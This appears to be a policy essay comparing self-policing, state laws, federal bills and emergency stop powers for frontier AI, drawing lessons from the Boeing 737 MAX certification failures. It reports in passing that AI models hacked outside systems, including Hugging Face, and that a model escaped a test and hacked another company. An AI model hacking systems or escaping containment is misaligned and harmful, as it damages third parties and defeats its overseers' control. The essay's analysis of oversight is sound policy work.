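These advantages help only if developers want to use them for safety. Supporters of self-policing can argue that the need for customers' trust and the threat of lawsuits give developers a reason to do so. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, says that safety is how a company earns trust. OpenAI faces a class action over its models' hack of Hugging Face, and Anthropic has warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". But lawsuits require courts and laws, so self-policing that depends on the threat of lawsuits still relies on the state.

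These advantages are better reasons for letting developers run the tests than for letting them set the limits. Knowing exactly how well a model can plan a cyberattack does not tell a company how much danger other people should have to accept. Knowledge inside a company is also useful only if the people who have it can act on it. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on the day Trump and the companies announced their safety accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The experts at Ümraniye were similarly unable to act on what they knew.

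### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, is the most important attempt so far to organise self-policing. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI of any kind, so the name does not limit the accord to machines cleverer than people.

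Each company agreed to four layers of controls and audits, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes at length:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
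- An external auditor or evaluator makes an independent assessment of the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The companies will also meet regularly to update standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary, and Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to write the four layers into law. They and the White House seem to differ on how much remains to be done. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta both called the accord a start. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" and, in Basu's account, treated the job as done.

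The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that usually opposes regulation, gave the accord qualified support. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) sees it as a path towards a standard for self-regulation and "in many ways a positive step", but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Tom Wheeler of the Brookings Institution, a more centrist think tank, objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. He had already argued in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that somebody needs to ensure that AI laboratories make decisions in the public interest.

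Wheeler's objection applies especially well to the external auditor. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that designed its controls to assess them, or exclude the biggest risks from the audit, and still meet its commitment. Desai runs a company that sells such audits, so she has a commercial interest in stricter rules. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) also comes from an auditor with that interest, who wants to stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Their argument is still sound, because a developer choosing between a strict auditor and a lenient one has an obvious reason to prefer the lenient one.

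The accord originally had no deadlines. In October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to oversee AI policy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists the vice president and the treasury secretary among its members. In December, the force agreed dates with the six companies. SpaceX has now taken the place of xAI, which it owns. By 31 December 2026, each company should form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting.

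The accord's dates make it more than a statement of good intentions. But as Stan (2026) observes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the auditor can start work a month before the deadline for the standards it is meant to check, and there is no deadline for it to finish.

### How the accord compares with human rights due diligence

Like Principle 11 of the Guiding Principles, the accord makes a company's responsibility independent of what the state does. The signatories state that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, and they commit to the four layers whether or not the law requires them. The accord follows the Guiding Principles less closely on the steps of due diligence.

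| Step of due diligence | What the accord provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Make people in the company responsible | An internal team and a board committee | Little |
| Identify and assess harm | Monitoring of capabilities and behaviour in training and use | Consultation with people at risk; most harms outside security |
| Prevent and reduce harm | A commitment to fix problems | A level of danger at which the company must stop |
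| Track results | Internal and external checks on the controls | Checks on what happens to people |
| Communicate | Reports to the board committee | Reports to the public |
| Provide remedy | Nothing for victims | Complaints process and compensation |

The accord is strongest on management. A warning like the ones OpenAI executives reportedly ignored would be more likely to reach the board if an internal team and an outside auditor both reported to a committee of directors. This is an improvement, even if the directors still owe their positions to the company.

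None of the four layers involves consulting the people a model could harm. This is a practical weakness as well as a matter of principle. A hospital, for example, knows which of its computers must never fail, but the developer of a model that can hack computers probably does not.

There is not much public reporting either. The December commitments include announcing a timetable for technical controls, which would show a company's plans but not its auditor's findings. The signatories say the four layers will give customers and the public confidence that the technology works as intended, but without published results, people would have to take this on trust.

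The accord's wording on remedy is a little misleading. The companies promise to "remediate" issues, which means repairing faulty controls or models, but remedy under Principle 22 means making amends to the people harmed. The accord offers no complaints process or compensation to a business whose systems a model has broken into, so that business would have to go to court.

The accord also leaves the US government's own duty unchanged, because a president's signature on a voluntary promise is at most one step towards protecting people.

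### What the safety frameworks promise

It is too early to know whether the companies will keep to the accord, but their safety frameworks have a longer record. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. Twelve have done so, but six, including the French developer Mistral and China's Zhipu AI, have not. A third of these companies have therefore not taken the easiest step in policing themselves, which is to write down the rules.

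SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored each of the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*). The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks; deciding how much risk is acceptable and measuring it; reducing it; and governance (who makes decisions and who checks them). A framework scores 0% on a criterion it never mentions and 100% on one it meets to the highest standard. A firm promise earns more than a statement that the company "may consider" something. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two more reviewed it for consistency.

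| Developer | Overall score | Governance score | Signed the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | Yes |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | Yes |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | No |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 11% | Yes, through Google |
| Microsoft | 18% | 24% | No |
| Amazon | 18% | 22% | No |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | Yes |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | Yes |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | No |
| Naver | 10% | 17% | No |
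| Cohere | 8% | 7% | No |
| Median | 18% | 20% | |

The scores look very poor, partly because the criteria describe an ideal that no AI company has reached. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a field so young compared with aviation or nuclear power. The scores also cover only what the frameworks promise, so they would be too low for a company with good habits but a vague document, and too high for one that ignores its own well-written rules. G42, an Emirati company, came third, but that may be less impressive because SaferAI helped it write its framework. Other ratings that use more kinds of evidence put Google DeepMind well above Meta.

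The fact that the field is young explains some results better than others. A company that copied any competitor's best practice on each criterion would score 51%, almost three times the median. In governance it would score 75%, against a median of 20%. Appointing a senior risk officer or an internal auditor requires no new science, yet seven of the twelve frameworks score zero on internal audit. The field's youth is a much more convincing explanation for the results on deciding and measuring acceptable risk, where even the combined best practice would score only 28%.

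The accord would help most with governance, since three of its four layers are about who checks whom. It would help much less with acceptable risk. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate, and many use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. An auditor can hardly check whether a company has kept its risk within a limit if the company hasn't defined one.

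Some developers have also weakened their promises or failed to keep them. An early draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. Its Grok 4 model, released the month before, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. xAI had also committed to sharing test results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Several other companies measure their risk partly against that of their competitors, which would allow the whole industry to lower its standards together.

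California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. This should make companies take their promises more seriously, but it may also encourage them to promise less, for example by saying only that they will act "as appropriate", which is a hard rule to break.

SaferAI's first study, in 2024, scored everything the companies had published rather than just their frameworks, so its results are not directly comparable with those of this second study. The newer scores are out of date for Anthropic, which changed its framework in February 2026.

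### Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment

Under SaferAI's criteria, a framework should specify how strong a company's protections must be for each level of danger that tests find in a model. If the company cannot provide those protections, it should pause development or deployment until it can. Anthropic had made a commitment of this kind without waiting for its competitors, but in February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in the third version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

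Anthropic's reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of development and the world could end up less safe. A careful company that fell behind would also find it harder to do useful safety research. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

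This is a serious argument, and giving it openly is better than quietly deleting a threshold. But a commitment to pause is useful only when pausing would hurt the developer. If the company with the highest-scoring framework drops its commitment because competitors are too close, other developers are unlikely to keep their promises to stop under the same pressure.

### Whether competition rules out restraint

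The strength of Anthropic's argument depends on what a pause by one company would achieve. Suppose that releasing a model adds a 1% risk of catastrophe by helping people make biological weapons. Suppose also that a competitor has a 90% chance of releasing an equally dangerous model anyway, and that a second such model would add no further risk. The first company would then lower the risk by only 0.1 percentage points if it held back alone, whereas the whole 1% would disappear if every developer had to hold back. With these invented numbers, a company could reasonably refuse to pause alone and still want a law that makes everyone pause.

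The argument is much weaker for a company that is well ahead. If the chance that a competitor will release such a model is only 20%, holding back removes 0.8 points of the risk. The leader also has more time to spare. So a developer that tells investors its models are far better than anyone else's cannot consistently tell critics that its restraint would make no difference.

A developer can also prevent some kinds of harm whatever its competitors do. When a model escapes from a test and hacks another company, for example, the developer could have prevented the hack by stopping the test. And competition is a poor excuse for leaving out precautions that cost little, such as an internal audit, which some competitors already have.

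Developers do face commercial pressure. Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion while warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Sam Altman said that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". This is weak evidence that a company can restrain itself, because OpenAI delayed the listing but not its technology. It announced a range of more autonomous products on the same day, and was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

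Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told the American broadcaster NPR that the race among developers leads them to make unsafe decisions while the public suffers the consequences, and that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself can reduce the harm. This seems right but incomplete. When a company says it would pause if others did, a common rule can solve that problem. The accord's regular meetings might produce such a rule, but it would bind only the companies that chose to attend, and competitors who agree to hold back products may face action under competition law. A statute would avoid both difficulties. Until there is one, each developer remains responsible for its own decisions, whatever its competitors do.

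The best reply to Pascal is that a national law would only move the race abroad. All six signatories are American, so Congress could bind all of them but not their Chinese competitors. After the White House meeting, Amodei spoke of the need to win the AI race "and win safely". According to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), Trump has rejected such calls, which makes a common rule for both countries less likely. The United States can therefore make the same argument about China that Anthropic makes about its competitors.

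That is a reasonable objection to a long pause by one country, but a weak objection to requiring secure test environments, published audit results or compensation for victims, because none of these would reduce American developers' lead by much. In the case of a pause, it supports negotiating with China rather than leaving the decision to the companies.

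## The case for dividing the work

Most of the laws and bills written for frontier AI since 2025 divide the work between developers and the state. Their premise is that developers know the most about their models, while only a government has the authority to decide how much danger the public should accept. Developers largely agree. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law, says that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules.

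Governments also know things that developers do not. OpenAI mentions classified intelligence and expertise in defending against biological and nuclear weapons. A developer can measure how well its model explains one step in making a pathogen, but a government may know better whether that step is what has held attackers back.

Human rights law allows a state to divide the work, as long as it can still find out whether people are safe and act if they are not. The proposals differ mainly in how much of that ability the state keeps.

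### Published plans in California, New York and Illinois

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down completely. He then convened a group of experts, who recommended an approach they called "trust but verify" in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). In 2025 the state legislature passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which followed much of their advice.

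California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, set up internal controls and protect whistleblowers. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into ones the public can monitor and the state can enforce. Developers decide what to put in their frameworks, but the state can fine them for breaking the promises they publish.

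*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, gives the best defence of this approach. It argues that lawmakers face a dilemma over evidence. If they act too early, they may entrench rules that do not work, and if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by making companies disclose how they manage risk, so that later laws can draw on what the state has learned. The report recommends that California build on SB 53 by strengthening the state's system for evaluating models and making sure that the government hears enough about serious incidents.

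So far California has trusted AI companies more than it has checked them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law provides no systematic way to check whether companies comply, so the state has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of its attorney general. The attorney general cannot fill this gap with new rules, because the legislature removed that power from the final bill, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. The state's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature.

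New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow a similar pattern. According to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, the main addition in Illinois is a requirement for independent audits. This requirement is an improvement because an auditor with access to a company's records may find a broken promise that no employee has dared to report.

### Minimum standards for the plan

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants the federal government to decide what counts as an adequate plan. Under its August 2026 proposal, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, developers would still write their own safety frameworks, because they have the deepest expertise. But a regulator would set binding minimum standards for five kinds of risk: biological, nuclear and similar weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and the automation of AI research.

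For each risk, the developer would have to explain how it tests for the danger, why those tests are good enough, which results would make it respond, and when it would notify the government. The regulator would review the standards periodically and could never lower the level of safety they require. A developer that showed a stronger safeguard was feasible could therefore lead the regulator to require it of all developers. This is good for the public, but it gives companies some reason to keep quiet about how well their safeguards work.

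The proposal distinguishes between checking whether a developer keeps the commitments in its framework (compliance) and checking whether the framework is good enough (adequacy). Private verifiers could eventually help check compliance, but only the government would judge adequacy.

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that federal examiners carry out all examinations at first, because it sees no healthy market in verification yet. Later, each developer would undergo one examination by the government and one by an accredited verifier of its choice. In the final phase, the developer would choose one verifier and the government would assign another, so that a lenient report from the first could be compared with the second's. Developers would pay their fees into a fund run by the regulator, which would pay the verifiers.

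The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, falls between this proposal and California's law. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act does not specify how much risk is too much. A code of practice, which several American developers have signed, adds detail but still lets each developer decide how much risk to accept.

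However, European law requires developers to reduce the risk itself, so a developer that faithfully follows a weak published plan can still break the law. The European Commission also has much stronger powers than California. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through experts it appoints, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce these duties.

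### A standards body that the industry pays for

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would give the testing to a private organisation. In his July 2026 essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he proposed a US-led standards body modelled on FINRA. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that FINRA oversees American stockbrokers, with funding from the industry and supervision by a government agency.

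Under a proposal by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, developers would at first voluntarily share their models with an AI standards body up to 30 days before release, so that it could test them for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities and for deception. If the tests proved "effective and robust", formal rules could quickly follow, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The body would also write the benchmarks for measuring risk, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026). If the body found major risks, it could coordinate a slowdown, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026).

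A coordinated slowdown would be the most valuable part of the plan, because it addresses the developers' complaint that none of them can pause unless the others do too. An industry body could also probably hire experts more easily than a government department. But the companies whose products it tested would fund it, and any of them could stay away during the voluntary phase, so the length of that phase would matter a great deal.

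The heads of the leading developers disagree about how much power the state should have. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block a model from its first day. Sam Altman of OpenAI preferred an international forum led by the United States. Even so, by September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a joint standards body that would test models before release, according to a CNN report cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

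Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers test each other's models. A competitor has a much stronger motive to find faults than an auditor who hopes to be hired again. But it also has a motive to exaggerate them, and few companies would want to show a rival an unreleased model.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change what companies do unless someone also requires companies to fix the problems the testers find. This applies to Hassabis's plan in its early form, when a developer could release a model despite a bad test result.

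### The proposals before Congress

Congress has not yet passed any of these designs. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and hire verifiers certified by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests frontier models. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the draft defines large developers as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

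The draft met opposition from several sides. The House Democratic Commission on AI rejected it within hours (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The most contentious part was a three-year ban on state rules for developing AI models (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far but thought the ban would make it do more harm than good.

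In July Obernolte and Trahan turned the part on frontier models into a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The duties in this bill increase with a developer's size:

- A company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a report on each model it releases and tell the government about serious incidents.
- If it has also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, it must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an auditor every year to check that it does.
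- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it must also retain a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework is good enough.

The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks and review them every year. The verifier would report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften the report first. The developer would then have 14 days to explain what it will do about any problems, and the verifier would have seven days to say whether that is enough.

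The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praises the bill for licensing verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law, since methods of testing models change quickly. That is a good argument, but the bill has odd gaps. A laboratory that had spent billions of investors' money and sold almost nothing would not have to write a framework, however dangerous its models were. The Commerce Department could raise the size thresholds but not lower them, even though better training methods may produce equally capable models with less computing power. The bill would also fine a developer for ignoring a verifier's report but not for rejecting its advice, leaving the department to decide when a correction is mandatory.

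Verifiers would have mixed incentives. The developer would choose and pay its verifier, as it does its auditor under the White House accord, but a verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved proved unsafe. However, victims could sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that verifiers should not have this protection once the public depends on their work, because it would excuse their negligence. This seems right, particularly because the state has a duty to ensure that victims can obtain a remedy.

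OpenAI's blueprint gives the government a larger role in testing models but less say over their release. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, once it had enough staff. It could recommend safeguards but not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response, and hire an outside auditor to check every year whether it had followed its own framework. This fits poorly with OpenAI's statement that governments must determine the safeguards, since the company would still make the final decision on every release. OpenAI has since backed the FRONTIER Act, under which it would lose that final say in an emergency.

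Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction. In June it asked Congress to require independent tests and to let the government block or delay dangerous models (Quartz, 2026). But a draft bill that it circulated in Congress, which Politico published in October, would make this much harder. Evaluators would only have to register with the Commerce Department. Hashim (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that they could certify themselves, and that the department could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock, the critic of the June draft, expects that such evaluators would compete to offer the easiest audit at the lowest price.

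Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft did not include everything the company would like in law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). The company has promised to rewrite the wording that would override state laws, according to Stanciuc (2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Hashim also says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security and on models that escape containment.

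None of these texts is close to becoming law. The FRONTIER Act went to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In August, after OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face, one of the bill's supporters wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

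### Stopping a model with or without a judge

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft use similar thresholds for a catastrophe: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Both let the state intervene only when the danger is imminent. They differ over whether a model stays available while the government and the developer argue about it.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary of commerce could immediately suspend a model through a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The developer could demand a hearing before the department, but courts could hear only constitutional challenges until the secretary made the order final. A final order would last 90 days, could be renewed, and would normally stay in force during a court case. The secretary would have to give written reasons and publish the final order.

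Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to persuade a federal court before blocking a model, which would remain available in the meantime. The court would not defer to the department's judgement. It would have to consider how a block might harm the developer, its users and the public, but Hashim reports that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that nothing requires the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use.

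Anthropic has reason to distrust officials, since the government used export controls to take two of its models off the market in June. The FRONTIER Act would address this problem by making its own procedure the only way any official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The government could still give a different reason, but it would find it harder to stop a model without explaining itself.

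Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a compromise in which an emergency order would take effect immediately but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If it did, the model would stay off the market while the court considered the request, up to a fixed limit. This seems the best of the three rules. A mistaken suspension costs a developer some days of sales, which is less serious than wrongly allowing the release of an open-weight model, since that cannot be undone. But officials who can keep a model off the market for 45 days without a judge could also use that power to punish a company they dislike. The compromise's main weakness is that a dangerous model could return by default if the court did not rule before the limit.

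### The designs compared

The FRONTIER Act stands for the June draft here, since it carries forward that draft's part on frontier models.

| Design | Who sets the limit | Who writes the plan | Who checks it | Who pays the checker | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laws (California, New York, Illinois) | Developer | Developer | State officials; auditors in Illinois | Taxpayers; developers in Illinois | Developer |
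| EU AI Act | Developer, subject to the Commission's review | Developer | European Commission | Mainly taxpayers | European Commission |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Federal regulator | Developer | Federal examiners, later with accredited verifiers | Taxpayers; developers through a public fund | Government for 72 hours, then a court |
| Hassabis's standards body | The body, through its benchmarks | Developer | The body | Industry | Developer at first; formal rules could follow |
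| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Department for minimum requirements; verifier for adequacy | Developer | Auditor and licensed verifier | Developer | Secretary of commerce |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Developer | Developer | CAISI and an auditor | Taxpayers for CAISI; developer for the auditor | Developer |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | Developer; the bill sets the threshold for a block | Developer | Self-certified evaluators | Developer | Federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |

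Developers write the plan in every design, so the disagreement is over the other columns. The two most detailed developer proposals, OpenAI's and Anthropic's, are also the ones under which the government would find it hardest to stop a release.

### Whether developers end up setting the standard

Suppose one developer promises to withhold any model that helps untrained people make a pathogen, while another promises only to take "appropriate measures". Both then release models that give the same help. A state that checks only whether companies keep their promises could fine the first developer but would struggle to fine the second. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that there are no standards if companies may define safety for themselves.

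SaferAI found that existing frameworks were weak on defining acceptable risk. The audits that Illinois requires would not correct this weakness.

Supporters of California's approach can reply that SB 53 is only a first step. Once companies have to publish their plans, outsiders can compare them, embarrass the weakest company and show lawmakers which safeguards are feasible. Singer and colleagues argue convincingly that the state would otherwise be writing rules with too little evidence. But this defence works only if the state can raise the standard later. California can do that now, but under Anthropic's draft neither the states nor the Commerce Department could, so a weak standard would last until Congress passed another law.

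This makes federal preemption, the power of Congress to override state laws, more important than it may look. The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers over transparency, audits and incident reports. The ban has no end date, but the Commerce Department could update the minimum requirements. Americans for Responsible Innovation would let states go further than the federal rules. That would protect people better if the federal regulator became timid, but developers would have to follow several sets of rules.

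A minimum standard does not answer the objection if it only lists the topics a developer's plan must cover. The FRONTIER Act requires each framework to explain how the developer identifies the risk thresholds it uses. The Commerce Department could read this as permission to set a threshold for all developers, or it could merely require each framework to include a section on thresholds. An administration that opposed regulation would probably do the latter.

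The bill's licensed verifiers are a better answer, because they would judge whether a plan is adequate and not just whether the developer follows it. But they would test whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a new model is expected to save 2,000 lives by speeding up medical research but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of helping someone kill a million people. The expected loss is 1,000 lives, so on a simple reading the model passes. Many people would reject that bargain, and those who might die are not necessarily those who would benefit. A firm hired by the developer should not accept it on their behalf, so the proposal to leave judgements of adequacy to the government is stronger on this point.

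A serious argument against having the state define adequacy now is that nobody knows how to measure it well. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, criticises OpenAI's blueprint because its most important requirements, including risk evaluations and audits, depend on methods that do not yet exist. The other designs have the same problem. A regulator that fixed a numerical limit today might choose a meaningless one, and developers would then train their models to meet it.

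A state can require a lot of developers without a perfect measure of risk. It can require each developer to name a test result that would make it stop, explain why that result is the right one, and submit the plan to an official who can reject it. It can also refuse to accept vague phrases such as "appropriate measures". The regulator needs to know enough about the model to recognise a poor explanation, but it doesn't need to know more than the developer does.

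The regulator needs enough skilled staff to judge the standards it sets. Americans for Responsible Innovation thinks the government can maintain the necessary expertise but may not have enough examiners to cover every developer continuously, so the group would eventually have private verifiers do the routine work. If Congress gave the regulator the power to set standards but no money for staff who could judge them, the regulator would probably copy the standards from the developers' own plans.

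## What happened when states left safety checks to firms

For decades, governments have relied on the firms they regulate to check safety, usually because they had too few experts of their own. Some of these arrangements ended in disasters that inquiries and courts later examined, often using internal emails and test results. Under Principle 5 of the Guiding Principles, a state keeps its obligations when it hands such checks to firms, so each inquiry also provides evidence about whether the state met them.

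### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

Before an American manufacturer can sell a new aircraft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify that the design is safe. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) explains that the FAA has let manufacturers' employees do part of this work since it was created in 1958, and that its predecessors used private individuals as early as the 1920s. The FAA does this because engineers at a company like Boeing know its aircraft better than outsiders do, and because a public agency can't employ enough specialists to check every part. AI developers give much the same reasons for testing their own models.

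Until 2005 the FAA appointed individual engineers to act on its behalf, and they dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. That year a new programme let the FAA authorise a whole company, which then appointed its own staff to the role. Boeing had about 1,500 of these "authorized representatives", who decided for the FAA whether designs met federal rules. Boeing paid and supervised them. Its managers also acted as intermediaries between the representatives and the FAA's specialists, partly so that the specialists would get fewer questions.

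*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, gives the most detailed account of what happened when a state left safety checks to a firm. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had between 42 and 45 staff. About 24 were engineers, so on average there was one engineer for more than 60 Boeing employees who did checks on the FAA's behalf. The FAA meant to review the newest and most safety-critical features itself. At first it kept responsibility for reviewing the safety documents on the software that later contributed to both 737 MAX crashes, but it then delegated those too.

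Boeing had given the MAX larger engines, which made it less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor, although the aircraft carried two. A faulty sensor could therefore make the software push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots struggled to pull it up.

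People at Boeing, including some of the representatives, knew a good deal about this danger:

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four representatives knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
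- In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and pilot training. A representative agreed.
- In 2016 a representative questioned whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly, and what false sensor readings would do to it. Boeing did not properly address these concerns, and the representative did not pass them on to the FAA.
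- In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft at low speed. Hours later it sought and got the FAA's permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash.

Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. All 346 people on board died. On both flights, a faulty sensor had repeatedly triggered MCAS.

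No rule required Boeing to share the simulator result, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure accepts that representatives did not always break the FAA's rules by staying silent. A representative could do the job as written by checking a design against each regulation, and still not tell the FAA about the main danger. Some may also have been afraid to speak up. In a survey Boeing ran in 2016, 39% of the representatives who replied perceived undue pressure, and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it.

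Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and the committee's Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. That is a reason to treat its judgements about blame with care. But its account of who knew what draws heavily on Boeing's records, and the figures on delegated tasks come from the Transportation Department's inspector general. The inspector general later found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, according to Bloomberg's *Watchdog calls FAA oversight still inadequate after reforms*. The process could therefore approve a dangerous aircraft even when people followed it.

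Congress reformed the process in December 2020, removing a requirement in the U.S. Code that the FAA, with some exceptions, "delegate fully" the functions listed in a company's procedures manual. Since January 2022 the FAA has had to approve each new representative. According to Elias, the law also bars supervisors from interfering with representatives' work, for example by harassing them or loading them with other duties. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical details of automated flight controls, including failures that could be catastrophic, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. That fine means little to Boeing, but the duty would probably have covered the 2012 simulator result. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Year-End Funding Bill Creates New Requirements for Aircraft Certification* notes that the law strengthened delegated certification and left its basic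 framework in place.

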